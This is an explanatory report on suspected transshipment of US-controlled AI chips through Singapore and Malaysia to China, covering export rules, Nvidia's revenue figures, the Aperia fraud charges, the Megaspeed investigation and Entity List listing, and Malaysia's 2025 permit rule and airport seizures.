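# Singapore as a suspected transshipment hub for AI chips in Southeast Asia

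## Why Singapore came under suspicion

Singapore is one of the world's main trading hubs, and much of what arrives there soon leaves for another country. This practice, called transshipment, is lawful. Since early 2025, however, US officials and legislators have suspected that the goods passing through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand include AI chips bound for China in breach of US export controls. An AI chip here means a processor for training or running AI models that is powerful enough to fall under those controls. These chips usually travel inside servers. Singapore has since charged three men with fraud over one batch of servers and investigated Megaspeed, a local cloud company. In November 2026, the US government began requiring a licence for advanced chips shipped to Singapore.

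### What the controls forbid

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, first restricted sales of high-performance AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule blocked sales of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as basically the same chips with less bandwidth for moving data in and out. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits.

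Washington has since loosened some of these controls. It lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and in January 2026 BIS began considering licences case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are above that level. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (IFP, 2026) estimates that the January change could allow exports of up to one million chips. The controls still apply after the first sale, so a company in Singapore that re-exports a controlled server to China needs a US licence, just as a seller in California would.

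Chinese companies want these chips because domestic makers cannot supply enough computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, projects that Huawei, China's best-known chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Selling smuggled chips is not a crime in China, so resellers there can advertise them openly, often at one and a half to two times the original price.

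### How a server gets to China, and how it can stay where it is

Dell, Supermicro and HPE build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them to data centres, directly or through intermediaries, as TrendForce's *Singapore Reportedly Probes NVIDIA Chip Shipments to Malaysia over China Diversion Concerns* (2025) explains. Suppose a trading company in Singapore orders a few hundred of these servers. The US maker asks who the end user will be, and the company names a data centre. The maker checks the names against the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that can receive controlled goods only under a licence, which BIS usually refuses. If it finds no match, it ships the servers. The trading company can then send them to a firm in Malaysia, which sends them on to China. Each leg has its own invoice and shipping papers, and the maker may see only those for the first leg.

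Diversion is delivery to a user or place other than the one declared or licensed. Export controls work only if someone can confirm the end user after the sale and detect when chips are rerouted through a third country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves don't provide a way to do either.

Singapore's company law also makes it harder to identify the real recipient of a shipment. The Financial Times has described "Singapore-washing", in which a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in the city or reincorporates there to attract less scrutiny. The Lowy Institute's *Chipping away at controls* links this to strong corporate secrecy rules and a register of nominee shareholders that the public cannot see. None of this is evidence of chip smuggling.

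In one case of alleged physical diversion, US prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California in August 2025 with sending controlled Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore. The prosecutors allege that the shipments ran from October 2022 to July 2025, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips.

Remote access does not require moving the chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and carry the finished models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking the story. Tom's Hardware reported that the engineers' company had earlier rented Malaysian servers through a subsidiary registered in Singapore, until the data centre's owner asked it to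 register in Malaysia instead.

At the time, sending the chips to China without a licence was an offence under US law, but renting them to a Chinese customer was generally permitted, subject to sanctions lists and some limits on end use. This was still the case when Epoch AI reviewed the rules in April 2026. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the November 2026 rule also targets remote access.

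### The billing figures

Nvidia's accounts first drew attention to Singapore. The Diplomat's *Singapore's Extra Large Order of Chips* reports that Singapore was the company's second-largest market in its 2025 financial year, which ended in January 2025, with nearly $24 billion of sales, or 18% of revenue. In the third quarter, the share was 22%. Because Singapore is a small country with limited room for data centres, these figures led people to ask where the chips had gone.

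Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, responded in parliament on 18 February 2025. He explained that Nvidia's figure recorded where customers were billed (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025). Global companies often buy through one regional hub and have the goods delivered elsewhere. Goods physically shipped into Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in that quarter, and they went mainly to large enterprises and the Singapore government. The Lowy Institute, citing Nvidia's statements, puts physical shipments at under 2%. The two figures seem to cover different periods and don't conflict. Nvidia also told the Singapore government that many customers use their Singapore entities to buy chips for products destined for the US and other Western countries.

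The gap between 18% and 1% does not measure smuggling, because a US cloud company that pays from a Singapore office and takes delivery in Texas would produce the same gap. Jamus Lim, an opposition MP who pressed ministers on the subject, called the practice legitimate accounting but warned that the headline number "invites commercial action".

The 1% figure doesn't rule out diversion through Singapore either. As the ministry worded it, the figure covers products that Nvidia sold. If Nvidia sells chips to Dell and Dell ships a finished server to a buyer in Singapore, Nvidia's figures may not count that as a delivery to Singapore. Even 1% of Nvidia's annual sales of roughly $130 billion is about $1.3 billion, around five times the value of the servers in Singapore's fraud case, so a large diversion scheme could fit within that share.

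Nvidia's more recent filings no longer help much in working out where its chips go. In the quarter to July 2025 Singapore still accounted for 22% of revenue by billing location, which Nvidia attributed to centralised invoicing, according to Wccftech. From the next quarter Nvidia sorted revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, so a US company's purchases now count as US revenue even if it pays through Singapore. On that basis the US accounted for $149.6 billion of about $216 billion in the 2026 financial year, TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports. The new method removes the misleading Singapore figure but doesn't show where chips are delivered. In a note reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, Nvidia cautions that the end customer and the shipping location may be somewhere other than the headquarters.

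### DeepSeek and the congressional inquiry

DeepSeek may be the reason the billing line drew attention beyond analysts. In January 2025, the Chinese start-up unsettled financial markets with an AI system that had reportedly cost $6 million and was comparable to OpenAI products that had cost billions. One possible explanation was that DeepSeek had chips it should not have been able to buy. The press soon reported that US officials were asking whether it had obtained them through third parties in Singapore.

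A congressional committee then opened an inquiry into Nvidia's sales in Southeast Asia. According to The Diplomat, the size of the Singapore figure prompted the inquiry, and committee members were concerned that vendors in Singapore and Malaysia had been part of a pipeline to DeepSeek. The committee recommended controls on shipments to certain countries because of a "high risk of diversion". Nvidia replied that "the revenue associated with Singapore does not indicate diversion to China", and Singapore's government said that Nvidia did not believe any of DeepSeek's chips had come through the country. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, raised chip sales in a call about tariffs with Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong. He said he was worried about unrestricted sales "not just to Singapore, but generally".

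Very little was established about DeepSeek. The Diplomat, TrendForce and the Lowy Institute all describe questions and denials from these months, but none describes a shipment traced from Singapore to the company. Nvidia's denial is weak evidence against such a shipment, since a seller deceived by a buyer would also believe that nothing had gone wrong. In a separate case that did become public, Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving Dell and Supermicro about who would use certain servers, which had gone on to Malaysia. The charges did not depend on where the servers ended up.

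US prosecutors have since made more specific allegations about the route. On 1 October 2026 they had the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, arrested on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers moved through Malaysia and Singapore to China with false end-user paperwork. This charge is also unproven. If proved, it would show that smugglers used Singapore as a waypoint, which is a narrower claim than the one about DeepSeek.

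### What Singapore's law covers

Singapore has its own export controls, which differ from the American ones. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002, enforced by Singapore Customs, governs the transfer and brokering of sensitive goods and technology. Its control list follows four multilateral regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Exporting listed goods or moving them through Singapore without the required permit is an offence, as is giving false information about them.

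The US chip controls are unilateral and belong to none of those regimes, and Tan told parliament that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce them. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, argued that any of 200 countries can announce its own export measures, and a small trading state cannot enforce them all. He wanted to be able to say the same thing in Beijing and in Washington.

Singapore can still act. Ministers expect companies in Singapore to take account of foreign controls that apply to them. The ministry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025) says Customs helps US investigators "to the extent our law permits". More importantly, deception is a crime whatever the goods are. Sending a server on to China need not break Singapore law if the server is not on Singapore's own control list, but telling Dell that it will stay in a Singapore data centre,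 when the buyer knows otherwise, can be fraud. This is why Singapore's prosecutors have concentrated on what buyers told their suppliers.

On 4 April 2025 Singapore Customs and the trade ministry set out the policy in a joint advisory to businesses. They acknowledged that several countries had imposed unilateral controls on advanced chips, and warned that they would act against anyone who used fraud or dishonesty to evade controls that applied to them. WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025) reports that they also encouraged firms to know their customers, screen end users and look out for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes. The advisory was guidance that supplemented existing law, and it did not make the American rules part of Singaporean law.

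The government used much the same language after the November 2026 rule, when a spokesperson said that Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with it to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could help the US check how companies use AI chips in the city (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

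### How many chips have reached China

Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled, and the estimates have grown enormously. In a 2023 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or plausibly the low thousands. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the figure for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

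CNAS based its estimate on a probability model built from press reports and other open sources. As a further check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though the report calls this data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a newer and larger estimate. Its median estimate is that all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

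Epoch estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, it added up the diversion cases in indictments and investigative journalism, reduced the total because some allegations may be false or overstated, and scaled it up to account for undetected cases. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, which gave about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the volume each one handles and allowed for chips that bypass the open market, which gave about 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the export side.

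| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | none given | hundreds to low thousands of chips |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | up to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between Epoch's two methods offers limited reassurance, because the resale method relies heavily on the CNAS model and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The export method also relies on very few cases. Almost nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list come from two sources: about 141,000 from a US indictment of people at Supermicro, and about 111,000 from press reports that chips were missing from Megaspeed's data centres. Courts had not yet tested most of the allegations when Epoch wrote. The Hao Global case, where a plea deal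 supports the belief that the chips reached China, accounts for only 1,776.

Customs records provide evidence independent of indictments and sellers' claims. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and suggests that Malaysia was the last stop before China.

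None of these totals is an estimate for Singapore. Two cases in Epoch's list centre on Singapore companies: Megaspeed and Aperia, the firm in the server fraud case. Together they account for about 121,000 H100-equivalents. Only 10,000 of those are from Aperia, and the rest dep
ends on whether the chips that reporters could not find in Megaspeed's data centres went to China.

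## Singapore's two investigations: the Aperia servers and Megaspeed

In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies that they suspected of making false declarations when buying servers. One part of this investigation has led to charges against five people and six companies, most of them connected with the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business. Another part concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company that bought far more Nvidia hardware. Neither Singapore nor the US had announced charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026.

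### The Aperia prosecution

On 27 February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation: Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aperia's chief executive; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a separate company called Luxuriate Your Life. K Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, outlined the case four days later. Gao and Hawkins (2025) reported in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* that the men had allegedly misled Dell and Supermicro about the end users of servers that then went from Singapore to Malaysia. Shanmugam said the police had acted on an anonymous tip-off, and that no foreign government had asked for the investigation.

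Prosecutors said in court on 13 March that the alleged offences involved more than US$390 million. According to a law firm's account, Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025), US$250 million of this related to Woon and Wei. The rest presumably relates to Li, whom prosecutors accuse of a separate deception.

In April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, with fraud. On 1 July they brought further charges against Lim, Woon and Li, and police announced that Wei would face further charges on 6 July. Lim, Woon and Wei now face charges of both fraud and money laundering, and Li faces an additional charge of fraudulent trading. Prosecutors also charged companies for the first time: Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and Luxuriate Your Life. Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia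 chips case* that police had seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million.

The July charges also set out the alleged deception in more detail. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Lim and Woon allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly posed as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life in November 2023 and told Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out. A supplier would find that claim hard to check, because leasing computing power is a normal business and other companies would be expected to use the machines.

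On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 money-laundering offences. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. The alleged proceeds of crime are the servers themselves, which prosecutors say Aperia obtained by fraud. Shi allegedly had reasonable grounds to believe this. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) counts Superphi and NJ Global Financial among the six companies brought to court.

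The resales support the fraud case, because a company that sells a server on is not its end user. They don't prove fraud, since a buyer can honestly plan to keep a server and later change its mind, but 41 sales make that explanation less likely. If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, as large Nvidia servers commonly do, they would contain about 7,300 chips. Epoch AI estimated that the whole Aperia case involved computing power equal to 10,000 H100s.

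None of these charges alleges a breach of US export law. Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors can prove it without showing that the servers contained restricted chips. In March 2025 Shanmugam said only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips". The charges remain allegations, and neither Chua nor AsiaOne reports any pleas.

The servers' final destination is still not publicly known. Shanmugam said in 2025 that he didn't know whether it was Malaysia, and that Singapore had asked Malaysia and the US for help finding out. AsiaOne's account of the November 2026 charges still describes the destination as unknown.

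### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing and AI infrastructure company based in Singapore, with subsidiaries elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, news organisations reported that US authorities were investigating whether it had helped Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia chips. Ang reported in November 2026 that the company had allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries, nearly twenty times the sum in the Aperia case.

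Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the company has also hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business.

The $7.5 billion worth of chips did not necessarily all enter China. The allegations also concern chips that went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and appeared to serve customers in China (Malaysiakini, *Miti*, 2026). US rules generally permitted this until November 2026 if those customers only had remote access. Showing that chips were physically diverted requires evidence that they left their declared data centres or never arrived there.

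Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of PT Megaspeed International Indonesia, Megaspeed's local subsidiary, after the FBI asked for help tracing chips that Megaspeed had bought. According to a Straits Times report cited by Ang, they found unused server racks with no graphics processors, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. This is more direct evidence than sales records because officials inspected the site, but it doesn't show where the chips went. They could be in China or in another data centre in the region.

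Malaysia has been more cautious. On 10 November 2026, the trade ministry commented on Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Three days later it stated that it had not "cleared" Speedmatrix or Megaspeed, apparently to stop people reading its earlier comments as an acquittal. Malaysiakini noted that the ministry did not explain what it might have cleared them of. The ministry and Malaysian customs were still checking whether the companies had imported and re-exported any chips, and if so, whether they had done so lawfully. The legality of any exports may depend partly on when they took place, since Malaysia began requiring a permit for such exports only in July 2025.

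### The inquiry into Alice Huang

Singapore published its own account on 12 November in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, was Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson, and the ministry describes her as one of the company's key controllers. Police were looking into possible false declarations about server purchases. They did not investigate her for espionage.

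The companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market". Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. The government's 1% figure could also miss servers that only pass through Singapore in this way.

On 24 June 2025, BIS officials visited Megaspeed to check what had happened to chips after delivery. Huang was present. The ministry says Singapore first learned of US interest in her and the company from this visit. Police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport, because she did not live in Singapore and might not return for further questioning.

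The police kept her passport for eight months. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded that they had too little evidence to establish that she had committed any offence relating to the declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, and she received a stern warning and a ban on re-entering Singapore for this. The police returned her passport on 26 February, and she left that day.

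Accounts of Alice Huang's position at Megaspeed differ. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that she was director and managing director from March to November 2023. The US government describes her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. These dates don't necessarily conflict, because a person can run a company without being a registered director.

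The investigation of Megaspeed itself continues, as does that of six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

### The US investigation and the Entity List

On 16 November, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement explaining what Washington had done about Megaspeed.

Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out the check in Singapore with local law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

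The departments were also responding to reports in The New York Times and Bloomberg that Commerce's investigation had paused or changed course after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025 (吳, 2026, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*). The joint statement presents the handover to Justice as the next step after the June check. But it gives no date for the handover and describes no investigative work after June 2025, so it doesn't settle whether the investigation paused.

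A week later, on 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The official notice lists three of the seven under Malaysia, three under Singapore and one under Thailand. The details below come from the transcription in 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026).

| Country in the notice | Company | Addresses and aliases |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Four addresses, including a unit numbered next to one of Speedmatrix's in a Johor commercial complex |
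| Malaysia | PT Megaspeed International | Three addresses, all in Malaysia |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix Sdn. Bhd. | The same three addresses as PT Megaspeed International |
| Singapore | Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Bras Basah Road |
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Three addresses; also known as 7Road International |
| Singapore | Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Three addresses |
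| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Bangkok; also known as 7Road International |

BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia and gave no Indonesian address, even though "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company and the name closely resembles that of the subsidiary that Indonesian officials raided. BIS didn't explain this in the notice, so it is unclear whether it meant the Indonesian company.

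News reports have called the other six companies "related" to Megaspeed. The shared names and addresses suggest this is true of several of them, but the notice doesn't include ownership details. Reuters reports that Apex is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to Bot Mutiny, Alibaba responded that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

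BIS listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" that they were diverting advanced chips and related hardware or would start to do so. It gave no examples, and the listing is not a finding that any of them smuggled chips. A US interagency committee can add a company by majority vote if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that such a risk exists. A criminal court requires far stronger evidence, so the US could blacklist Megaspeed on evidence that might not have been enough for Singapore to charge anyone.

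For these seven, the licence requirement covers everything under US export regulations, from AI chips to ordinary software. It applies to re-exports and transfers within a country as well as direct shipments from the US. Goods already on their way on 23 November could still be delivered under the old terms until 23 December. The immediate effect on Megaspeed's purchases from Nvidia is probably small, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the listing makes it harder for the company to buy through other suppliers.

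These were apparently the first additions to the Entity List in over a year. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that BIS made none between October 2025 and late June 2026, and 日本時事新聞 found that BIS's only earlier Entity List rules of 2026, both from August, removed entries. This pause may partly explain why Megaspeed stayed off the list for so long.

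### Did Singapore let a suspect go?

Some observers have accused Singapore of letting Huang go. The government replies that it lacked evidence and that the US supplied little of what it had asked for. Police particularly wanted information about Supermicro, which they say gave them only limited cooperation. On 7 July 2025, the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers asked US authorities to help secure the company's cooperation. From September, they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

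This defence is reasonable for the declarations. If a buyer lies to an American supplier, much of the best evidence is in the supplier's files: the order, the emails and any end-user form. Evidence of where a server finally went is probably outside Singapore too. Chee Wee Kiong argued similarly in The Straits Times' *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026) that Singapore cannot be blamed for failing to prove facts when others held the evidence, and that the authorities could not hold someone indefinitely just because her case had attracted international attention.

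The defence is less convincing for the warning. Police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information, which can itself be an offence in Singapore. They had conducted the interviews themselves, so they already had at least part of the evidence. The ministry says only that it has dealt with other cases in a similar way. Prosecuting her for giving false information would not have shown where any chips went, but it might have kept her in Singapore while police waited for the American records.

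The US has not publicly answered the complaint. The joint statement, issued four days after Singapore's, mentions the cooperation on the June 2025 check but not the requests about Supermicro. One possible explanation, which neither government has confirmed, is that US prosecutors have their own case against people at Supermicro and may not want to share evidence from it.

The United States could also have acted while Huang was in Singapore. The Commerce Department had been investigating her company since 2024, and the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation sometime after the June 2025 check. A US charge could have been grounds for an extradition request, but the Justice Department had announced no charges against Megaspeed when it issued its statement in November 2026, which referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". The lack of charges doesn't show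 that Huang was innocent, but it suggests that US investigators, like Singapore's, found the case hard to prove.

Singapore and the US agreed to continue discussing the Megaspeed case when Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, visited Washington on 12 and 13 November, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026). Singapore is still trying to identify the end users of Megaspeed's chips and verify the documents behind the purchases. Even if it finds enough evidence to charge someone, it may struggle to bring them to court because Huang and the six people still under investigation are all outside the country.

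## Malaysia: the 2025 permit rule and the data centres of Johor

The servers in Singapore's fraud case went on to Malaysia, where the US was also asking for tighter checks. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering it. The Americans wanted servers to reach their intended destinations and not "suddenly move to another ship", Fortune reported, citing his interview with the Financial Times. Zafrul formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten regulation of data centres. Four months later Malaysia introduced a permit rule for chips leaving the country, not those arriving.

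### The rule of 14 July 2025

The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the rule on 14 July 2025, with immediate effect. According to MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), anyone who exports high-performance US AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through it to another country, needs a strategic trade permit.

The legal basis is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which Malaysia passed after the UN Security Council told member states to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. The Act works mainly through a list of controlled goods, and these AI chips were not on it. MITI therefore used section 12, a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods that may be used in a "restricted activity". That term covers work supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, and dealings with people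 who do such work. MITI presented the rule as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list. The chips were still unlisted a year later, when Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the measure (*Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) defines the goods by two measures. The first is total processing performance:

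TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 300 × 16, or 4,800. The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistor designs.

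The rule covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. The threshold drops to 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and to 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. Chips below 4,800 are exempt if their makers did not design or market them for data centres. Servers containing a covered chip also need a permit. The thresholds mirror the American ones, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. Nvidia's H20 falls below the American thresholds, so it should fall below Malaysia's too.

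An exporter checks the chip against these limits. If the chip meets them, or the exporter can't tell, the exporter emails an assessment form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* includes the form, which requires the end user's name and address, the final destination and the intended use. The secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. A permit application must include the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin.

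The licence requirement ties Malaysia's permit procedure directly to American decisions, a link that Singapore's law lacks. A smuggler has no US licence to submit and won't apply for a permit, so the rule affects smuggling mainly by giving Malaysian customs its own grounds for stopping a shipment.

An individual who intentionally or knowingly breaks section 12 can face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about US$2.4 million), or both. A company can be fined up to RM20 million. For unintentional breaches, the maximum is five years in prison and a RM5 million fine for an individual, and a RM10 million fine for a company.

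### Does every shipment need a permit?

MITI's announcement covered all exports of high-performance US chips, but the law behind it may be narrower. Under the directive, exporters must give 30 days' notice if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the chips for a restricted activity. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) argues that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction has no duty to notify anyone. A trader sending H100s to a Chinese internet company for a chatbot could then argue that the notice requirement did not apply. Baker McKenzie also considered it unclear how closely MITI would examine exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

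The two firms also point out that the announcement referred to chips of US origin, whereas the directive applies to any chip above the thresholds, regardless of origin.

MITI's guide for industry takes the broader view and requires the form for every chip that meets the technical limits. The ministry may be able to support that view with its *FAQ* on the Act, which explains that the duty to notify also arises when the authority itself has informed the exporter about an item. But the directive doesn't expressly rely on this, and a defendant could contest it. Adding the chips to the main list would remove the problem, because listed goods need a permit whatever the exporter suspects.

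### Imports and end users

The Strategic Trade Act does not control imports. A company can bring AI chips into Malaysia without a licence, and data centres don't have to disclose their end users, as Teoh reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). The rule Malaysia introduced therefore falls well short of what Washington requested. An inspector can't tell that servers have disappeared from a data centre without knowing how many arrived. Customs declarations can help, but they depend on the importer describing the goods accurately, and they don't show who later rents the machines.

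On 19 November 2026 the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysian authorities would check whether chips brought into or routed through the country had left again, and whether those shipments were lawful. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that the review will use domestic law and cover more companies than the earlier checks on Megaspeed and Speedmatrix.

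### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs announced two large seizures of AI servers in 2026, one in June and one in October, both from the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. Free zones handle many goods that never formally enter the Malaysian market, and MITI had specifically included them in the permit rule. The Straits Times reported the June seizure in *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), and Fortune reported the October one in *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

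| | June seizure | October seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Date of inspection | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | RM52.9 million (about US$13 million) | about RM50 million (US$12.2 million) |
| False declaration | "computer components" | electric components |
| Next destination | another country in Asia | another country in Asia |

In both cases customs called in a Malaysian company that had helped with the shipment. Officials said the smugglers had listed Malaysia as a transit point so that the servers would face fewer restrictions at the next stop. They did not name the destination in either case, and they gave the origin of the October shipment only as an Asian country. Neither shipment has been publicly linked to Singapore, and neither is known to have been bound for China.

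The servers shipped in October were worth about US$400,000 each on average, more than twice the June average. The later shipment may have contained newer chips, although customs did not identify them.

The seizures show that people were moving AI servers through Malaysia under false descriptions after the permit rule took effect. Customs also applied the broader reading of the rule, treating the lack of a permit as a violation without publicly alleging any connection with weapons of mass destruction. A court might still adopt the narrower reading.

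The seizures show much less about the total flow. If each server held eight chips, the two shipments contained about 800, against Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Together they were worth about US$25 million, less than 1% of the roughly $3 billion of smuggling that the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures may reflect. The seizures alone don't show whether customs caught most of what passed through the airport in 2026 or only a small part of it.

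Customs also believes that the October servers are linked to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the June one. The seizures may therefore reveal more about one group's methods than about smuggling in general. The group apparently returned to the same airport four months after losing 72 servers, which suggests that it still expected some shipments to get through.

### Why data centres moved to Johor

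The airport shipments were supposed to leave Malaysia almost as soon as they arrived. Most of the country's computing capacity is in Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore, where companies install servers and run them for years.

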